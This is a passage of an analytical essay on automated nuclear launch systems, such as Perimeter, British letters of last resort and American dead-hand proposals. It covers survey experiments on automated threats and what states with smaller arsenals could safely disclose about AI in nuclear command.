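A description detailed enough to be convincing might help an enemy defeat the system. An enemy could bomb the bunkers if it knew their locations, or jam the radio signals if it knew their frequencies. If sensors alone controlled the launch, anyone who knew the launch conditions would also know how to start a nuclear war.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who learned of a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack.

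An enemy may also be deterred without being certain that a back-up exists. Suppose it thinks that killing the other side's leaders would have a 40% chance of preventing retaliation if there were no back-up. If it sees a 50% chance that a working back-up exists, its chance of escaping retaliation falls to

0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

or 20%. Convincing it that the chance of a back-up is 90% would reduce this to 4%. The numbers are invented, but few governments would attack with an 80% chance of nuclear retaliation, so the extra certainty might add little. Doubt works less well against a leader who is desperate or who believes that an attack is coming anyway.

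In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government might prefer ambiguity because openly activating an automated system would damage its reputation and could escalate a crisis. They compare this to the United States' policy of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. The comparison is imperfect because an automatic launch system is designed to remove the later choice that ambiguity about Taiwan leaves to a president.

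### The case against having such a system

An automatic system could retaliate when its owners would not have wanted to. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. Sensors near Moscow could detect an explosion but could not distinguish an American missile from a Soviet accident or another country's attack. If the explosion had also cut the links to the leadership, the system might have treated an isolated disaster as the start of a war.

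When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was switched on only in a crisis. That would prevent most accidents in peacetime, but a nuclear accident is more likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and communications are overloaded.

Even if the system judged the attack correctly, retaliation would kill millions of people without saving anyone killed in that attack. Supporters can reply that the threat of retaliation exists to prevent the first attack, and that a government might invite one by admitting it would not retaliate. That reply supports making an enemy expect retaliation, which a government can do without giving the decision to a machine.

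### British letters of last resort

Britain relies on handwritten letters, which each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government and killed anyone else authorised to order retaliation. The prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

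Britain's prime minister writes letters of last resort, which tell the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters' existence is public, but their contents are secret. An enemy therefore knows that killing the prime minister may not prevent retaliation, and even a prime minister who has decided against retaliation can still deter an attack. An automatic launch system that can only fire would not let a leader deter an attack while secretly choosing not to retaliate.

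Britain can be open about the letters because an enemy who knows about them still cannot find the submarine. A commander can also spend days establishing what has happened, whereas the operators of a fixed bunker may have to act before another missile destroys it. Russia could therefore copy the division between a public mechanism and secret instructions more easily for its submarines than for Perimeter. However, the letters do not prevent a commander from wrongly concluding that his government is gone, and he would have nobody at home to correct him.

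### The American debate

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They worried that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, would leave a president too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. In such a system, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect the attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces.

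This would have automated more than Perimeter did, since the software would have assessed the attack as well as passing on an order. Lowther and McGiffin also considered making forces better able to survive an attack, adopting a policy of striking first on intelligence warnings, and placing American missiles close enough to give an enemy equally little warning. They acknowledged that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was the shrinking time for a decision, not any one solution.

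The response to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal was largely hostile. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised it as giving AI control of the launch button. Lowther replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers and that their argument was more nuanced.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time, although its target is harder to predict. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Some American missile submarines are always at sea and would survive an attack on the capital. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with an enemy that was feeding it false data and destroying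 its sensors. He suggested mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or American letters of last resort.

O'Brien's argument is stronger, because short flight times do not prevent submarines from retaliating. An automated system would be more useful to a country whose submarines or command links were in greater danger. Participants in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

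Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) with a more detailed design. Soon after an election, the president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would remind the president of that choice in manual mode, or carry it out by itself in automatic mode. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and notify the adversary, much as Belyakov had proposed in 1985.

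Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment before the system passed it on, and people would step in if the results differed. This is safer than relying on one algorithm only if the algorithms make different mistakes. If three algorithms each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 tests and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion tests. If the same unusual sunlight causes errors in all three, they could be wrong together nearly once in 1,000. The most useful part of the proposal, having presidents think through their options before a crisis, does not require an automatic mode.

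### Survey experiments on automated threats

A state could also use automation to get its way in a crisis it had started. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this might work, using a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the final decision, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

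The researchers put the scenario to two samples of the British public and to 117 members of Parliament. In the first public study, the text stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later studies left that sentence out, which made the contrast less stark. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read both, in random order. This table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from those to the human-controlled one.

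| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

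In the first study, 20% of MPs who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Both groups put the chance of nuclear use at about 39%, yet MPs who read the automated threat were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down. With only 117 MPs in the study, the result could also be partly due to chance.

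Respondents also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Among MPs, an explicit threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about four points compared with this warning, while adding automation made almost no difference. In the first public study, however, explicit threats had drawbacks for Russia, because they made people see it as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

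Survey answers can show which of two threats alarms people more. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably caused the differences in the studies of the public. The answers are a poor guide to how many people would stand firm in a real crisis. Between 42% and 47% of the first sample supported defying Putin, but their answers did not put their families at risk. MPs also answered alone, without the intelligence briefings, allies and cabinet colleagues that would influence a real decision.

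The experiments provide even less evidence about disclosure. The scenario told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's claim, so they did not have to judge whether it was true. A real government would have to judge such a claim without being able to see the software. The threat in the experiments was also to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. People may doubt that a human leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia but readily believe that officers would retaliate for the destruction of Moscow. If so, automation would add less credibility to a threat of retaliation than it did to the threat in these studies.

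### What a state could safely disclose

A state that has a back-up system could disclose its general rules while keeping the technical details secret.

| Fact | Effect on deterrence | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A back-up system exists | Strengthens it | Rivals may look harder for its weaknesses |
| A human crew must decide to launch | Probably little change | A rival may hope the crew will refuse |
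| Warning data alone can never cause a launch | Little change if the forces can survive an attack | A rival learns that it will not face an immediate response from this system |
| Only national leaders can activate it | Little change | A rival may try to strike before they do |
| Whether it is active now | Depends on the answer | A rival learns when to attack, or takes the news as a threat |
| Bunker sites, radio frequencies and exact sensor settings | Weakens it | A rival could disable the system or set it off |

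The presence of a human crew is the most useful of these facts to disclose. A rival would learn that a sensor fault could not start a war by itself, and an attacker would gain almost no technical help. The state would have to say that officers must still decide whether to fire after the leaders have died, and that they may choose not to, because a general declaration of human control would be too vague.

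A rival could not easily check this claim. But a government trying to frighten its enemies would gain more by hinting that no human could stop the launch, so the claim is a little more believable from a state that has used such hints before. Russia could support the claim by letting retired officers describe their training to foreign specialists, as Yarynich did on his own initiative. The officers would not have to reveal where they had served.

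Timing would affect how a rival interpreted the disclosure. In peacetime, Moscow could disclose that Perimeter has a crew and explain what the crew must confirm before acting. If Moscow first disclosed this after activating the system in a crisis, Washington would probably interpret it as a threat. Under both the 1985 Soviet proposal and the 2024 American one, the rival would have received notice at that point.

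## Why states with smaller arsenals resist transparency

One careless disclosure is more likely to leave a state with a hundred warheads defenceless than it was the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands when it built Perimeter. Chinese scholars in particular give this as a reason for telling rivals so little.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a surprise attack destroys 90% of a state's nuclear weapons. A state that began with 1,500 still has 150, while one that began with 100 has ten. Now suppose the attacker first learns something useful, such as which roads the mobile launchers use, and destroys 98%. The larger state keeps 30 weapons and the smaller keeps two, which missile defences might stop.

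| Weapons before the attack | Left after losing 90% | Left after losing 98% | Still left if defences then stop ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 600 | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 30 | 20 |

The example probably understates the difference. If every weapon had its own site, an attacker aiming two warheads at each site would need 200 warheads against the smaller state and 3,000 against the larger. New START allowed each side to deploy only 1,550.

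A state can protect a small nuclear force by hiding how many weapons it has, as well as where they are. A rival that has found 90 weapons and knows there are 100 can expect at most ten in retaliation if it destroys those 90. If it thinks there might be 200, it has to allow for 110.

If an attacker cuts the only route for a launch order, a state cannot launch its surviving missiles, whether it has ten or 150. A state with a large arsenal is safer from such an attack only if it has more routes. A rival that learned of one weak link could do more damage to a compact command system like India's or Pakistan's than to one with more routes.

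### China

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, set out the Chinese case in a 2016 chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. He argued that China could not be sure of retaliating after a first strike, so it relied on keeping its rivals unsure too. It would therefore harm China to disclose its exact number of weapons, their locations, or the range, accuracy and guidance of its missiles. Disclosing the rough size of the arsenal would do no harm, and announcing flight tests might even strengthen deterrence. Wu did not discuss whether command procedures were safe to disclose.

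China's official policy puts transparency about intentions before transparency about capabilities. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, describes "transparency in intentions and policies" as the most practical kind and offers China's no-first-use pledge as the main example. It adds that each state should decide voluntarily what to disclose. It says that command is highly centralised and that units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. It also says that China is improving its early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", but the nuclear part of the paper does not mention whether any of this involves AI.

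Western scholars usually reply that capabilities are a better guide than intentions, because a government can change its intentions much faster than its forces. That argument is good for missiles and submarines but weaker for AI, because engineers can replace a program overnight, and a description of today's software might go out of date as quickly as a statement of intent.

American officials dispute that China has been open even about its intentions. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, complained that China had given no indication, in the white paper or elsewhere, of its "intent or endpoint", according to Schneider's *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026).

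China's arsenal has outgrown the small force Wu described. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, cites estimates that the arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Satellite images show 320 new missile silos, and Chinese missile submarines reportedly now patrol continuously. He thinks China should stop treating arms control as a trick to hold it back, and put more weight on reassuring others. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will do so until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. They still worry about American missile defences and about weapons designed to destroy China's.

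Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?*, suggests that China may already be more open to voluntary measures because it is more confident in its forces. However, anyone with commercial satellite images can find China's new silos, so the survival of the missiles inside depends on their numbers or on launching them before an attack arrives. If China came to rely on launch on warning, its warning software and command links would be among its most valuable secrets. It might then disclose more about the size of its arsenal while saying less about the AI that helps detect an attack.

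### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have both disclosed who is in charge of their nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced its National Command Authority in 2000, and India described its command councils in 2003. India also said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, without saying who was in them. Neither country has published the procedure officers would follow to judge a warning or send an order.

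Pakistan watches India, while India watches both Pakistan and China. If India told Pakistan which Indian warning sensors were unreliable, to reduce panic over a false alarm, China could learn about the weakness too. Pakistan also has to consider conventional attacks on its command posts. Perry World House notes that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory during the fighting of May 2025. And because Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, describing how it would approve their use on a battlefield might show India how far Indian forces could advance without triggering a nuclear response.

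Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the nuclear installations, such as reactors and fuel plants, that they have agreed not to attack. The lists don't cover weapon stores or launchers. A government gives up little by naming a reactor that its rival can already see, especially in return for a promise not to attack it.

### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, though outside analysts usually estimate that it has about 90. Its governments have said for decades that Israel will not be the first to introduce such weapons into the Middle East. A government with this policy cannot easily declare that people control its nuclear weapons, because it would be admitting that it has them.

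The first-strike argument explains Israel's silence poorly, since none of its regional rivals is known to have nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is political. If Israel openly admitted that it has nuclear weapons, neighbouring governments would come under pressure to seek their own, and the United States, which opposes their spread, would be embarrassed. Even a harmless statement about software in its nuclear forces would cause both problems.

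### North Korea

North Korea has one of the smallest arsenals, but has published more than most about what would happen if an enemy attacked its leadership. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as an attempt to deter a strike on Kim by showing that it would not stop retaliation. American and South Korean forces have practised strikes on the North's leadership.

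"Automatically" need not mean that a machine would launch the missiles. The law also describes a command body, appointed by Kim, that helps him throughout the process from decision to execution. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) takes this as a sign that people remain involved. It considers it most likely that officers would transmit an order prepared in advance without reconsidering it, which would leave them in the loop but with no decision to make.

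The condition in North Korea's law is worryingly loose. It requires only that an attack has placed the command system "in danger", so a conventional missile landing near a headquarters might be enough. Perimeter's operators had to confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of two command centres. The law does not specify who or what would judge the danger, and Kim told a party congress in 2026 to develop AI for national defence.

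North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, allows Kim to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to the command body. Specialists disagree about what has changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the clause probably publicises old plans and traces delegation to the 2022 law, although the site's earlier analysis found nothing in that law about delegating launch authority. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the clause the country's first mention of delegation. Fox News (2026) reported that the revision required an automatic strike, but the sentence it quoted is nearly identical to one in the 2022 law and does not appear in the new article on command.

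North Korea's disclosures show that a state with a small arsenal can benefit from publicity. The law conveys Kim's warning without revealing bunker locations or radio frequencies. But he published it to frighten his enemies, and it gives South Korea new reasons to fear that a mistake in a crisis could start a nuclear war.

### France and the United Kingdom

*France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) cites estimates that France has about 290 nuclear weapons and Britain about 225. Both have fewer weapons than China, yet their 2022 promise of human control goes further than China's 2024 statement.

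Wu explains in the Carnegie Endowment volume that each country always keeps at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea. A rival that knows exactly how many missiles France owns still cannot find that submarine. How well a force can hide therefore matters more than its size. The 100-weapon state in the example would have less to fear from disclosure if 40 of its weapons were on submarines that nobody could track.

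France and Britain have become more secretive about warhead numbers. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its warheads. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) points out that France was open about the size of its stockpile for decades. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered more warheads and ended the practice. He said this was "to put an end to any speculation", according to European Pravda's *Macron* (2026), but withholding the figures seems more likely to encourage speculation.

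Britain and France both became less open as they planned for larger arsenals, which gives reason to doubt that China will open up as its own arsenal grows. The French case is more encouraging for transparency about AI, because Macron could stop publishing warhead numbers without withdrawing France's promise of human control. France had repeated that promise only five months before his speech.

### Who decides, and where the links are

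A statement that people decide on nuclear use does not help a rival find launchers or jam radios, so it does not change how many weapons would survive a first strike. Fear of a first strike is therefore a poor reason to refuse to make a statement like the one India made at the United Nations in 2025.

A promise that names the leader is an exception, because an enemy would then know whom to kill. India's unnamed alternate chains of command and Britain's letters of last resort avoid that risk.

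It is harder to judge which procedures a state can safely disclose. If a government reveals that officers must compare satellite and radar data before they report an attack, a rival learns that the government has both kinds of sensor, which the rival probably knew. If the government adds that the comparison takes ten minutes, the rival learns that a missile arriving in eight would land before officers could report it. That would matter a great deal to a state that plans to launch on warning, but very little to one that plans to absorb the attack and respond later.

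China's stated policy is to strike only after an enemy has attacked it. If it would wait for the warheads to land, describing how its officers assess a warning would be less risky for China than for the United States. Its silence might mean it is moving towards launch on warning, but it might equally be habit. In 2016 Wu noted that the address of China's missile force headquarters was still secret and did not appear on maps, although several American officials had visited it.

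Trust has also affected transparency, regardless of arsenal size. In the 1980s and 1990s, when China had far fewer weapons than it has now, it let American visitors into almost all the facilities where it developed nuclear weapons, knowing that some of them were intelligence officers. The visits stopped after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The visits don't refute the first-strike argument, because showing a laboratory does not help an enemy find missiles, but they suggest that fear of a first strike was never China's only consideration.

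### What else secrecy might hide

Critics suspect that small nuclear powers use their vulnerability as an excuse for secrecy. Secrecy can also hide poor equipment or keep open the option of building more weapons, changing doctrine or automating more of the command system. The abstentions of China, India and Pakistan on General Assembly resolution 80/23 give the critics some support, since the resolution let governments withhold anything sensitive.

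If states with smaller arsenals resist transparency because their equipment is poor, their resistance is partly justified, since a gap in early warning is worth hiding. Their case is less convincing if the equipment tends to raise false alarms, because a false alarm could lead them to attack a rival by mistake.

Secrecy can also keep a state's options open. In 2016, Wu argued that suspicions of a huge hidden Chinese arsenal were baseless, because China had produced only enough nuclear material for a few hundred weapons. He was probably right about the arsenal at the time, and critics were wrong to infer thousands of weapons from China's silence. But they were right that silence left room for a rapid build-up. China's stockpile has since more than doubled, by the estimates Wu now cites, and outsiders learned of its silo fields from satellite images.

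Sometimes a government cannot explain its plans because it has not decided what it will do. China mastered neutron bomb technology in the 1980s but never deployed the weapon, which kills mainly by radiation. Foreigners who asked about its purpose received no clear answer because, Wu says, the government had not decided. A ministry testing a machine-learning missile classifier today might be in the same position. It could still tell rivals that it was running tests and had made no decision.

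Some Chinese scholars also doubt that openness would benefit China. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng argue that the United States gains most when a rival rejects its demands for transparency, because it can then portray that rival as dangerous. Guo Rui found that Western news media gave China more credit for openness when their countries had better relations with it. Wu himself accepts that transparency can resolve only problems caused by misunderstanding.

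Secrecy can still endanger the weapons it is meant to protect. According to Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), uncertainty about China's build-up has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned no first use. American strategists are now discussing whether to deploy more warheads against China's new silos, which would put the weapons in them at greater risk.

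### Measures that small arsenals could accept

A transparency measure designed for states with smaller arsenals would reveal how people make decisions while keeping secret where forces are and how the networks connecting them are laid out.

| State | A step that might suit it | What it could keep secret | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Say that officers must confirm a software warning before it reaches the leaders | Sensor sites, software, forces on alert | Beijing wants better political relations first |
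| India and Pakistan | Notify each other of false alarms that affect their forces | Launcher locations, conditions for nuclear use | India also has to think about China |
| Israel | Endorse human control as a rule for every state | Whether it has nuclear weapons | Even this might look like an admission |
| North Korea | Say that a person must judge whether its command is under attack | Who that person is, and where | It may prefer its enemies to be afraid |
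| France and the United Kingdom | Define the "critical" actions in their 2022 promise | Submarine positions, radio frequencies | Ministers may want to keep the wording flexible |

A moratorium on certain AI models in nuclear command would also reveal little, because a state with a smaller arsenal could join without describing its existing systems. In 2023 Saltini recommended that the P5 quickly agree to one covering high-risk models, including large language models. She suggested that officials discuss human control while experts in unofficial talks work on technical matters, such as how to make oversight effective. However, rivals could not check whether a state had complied, and governments would have to agree on which models counted as high-risk.

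India and Pakistan could add a statement about AI to their yearly exchange of installation lists, without creating a new institution. For example, each could describe how it trains its warning officers to question the software they use, without naming that software. A bilateral exchange would also let them avoid discussing the subject in front of the P5, although India would have to assume that China might learn what it told Pakistan.

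Chatham House proposes that Washington and Beijing exchange assessments of new military technologies instead of data about their own forces. For example, the United States might tell China that it believes Chinese early-warning systems use machine learning to combine sensor data, and explain why this is a concern. China could then comment or correct any mistakes. This would suit a secretive government because it could choose what to answer. But if China corrected only the false claims, American analysts would conclude that the rest were true. The two sides could limit this risk by agreeing beforehand not to comment on claims about sensors or locations, whether right or wrong.

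Chinese officials have long argued that the larger powers should disclose first. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a delegate from China's legislature, told an international meeting that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals had a duty to disclose their weapons before others did. This is fair, since the same disclosure leaves a larger arsenal less vulnerable to a first strike than a smaller one. The United States could publish a list of the functions it reserves for humans and the rules its officers follow when software reports an attack, then invite other states to respond in as much detail as they safely could.

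Wu wants Washington to go further by showing restraint in its missile defences and offensive weapons, and by accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other's retaliation. He admits that American politics is moving the other way, with plans for more warheads and the Golden Dome missile defence system. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials also increasingly insist that the two countries stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues. The United States could therefore publish its rules first and receive nothing in return for years.

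An easier first step would be to restore American support for semi-official talks, in which officials take part alongside scholars. The Pentagon ended its support in 2019 because official talks had made no progress. Wu says these meetings let officers from China's missile force watch nuclear discussions with foreigners and gain the confidence to join official talks later. Those officers would know better than most diplomats which facts about a warning centre China could disclose without helping an enemy.
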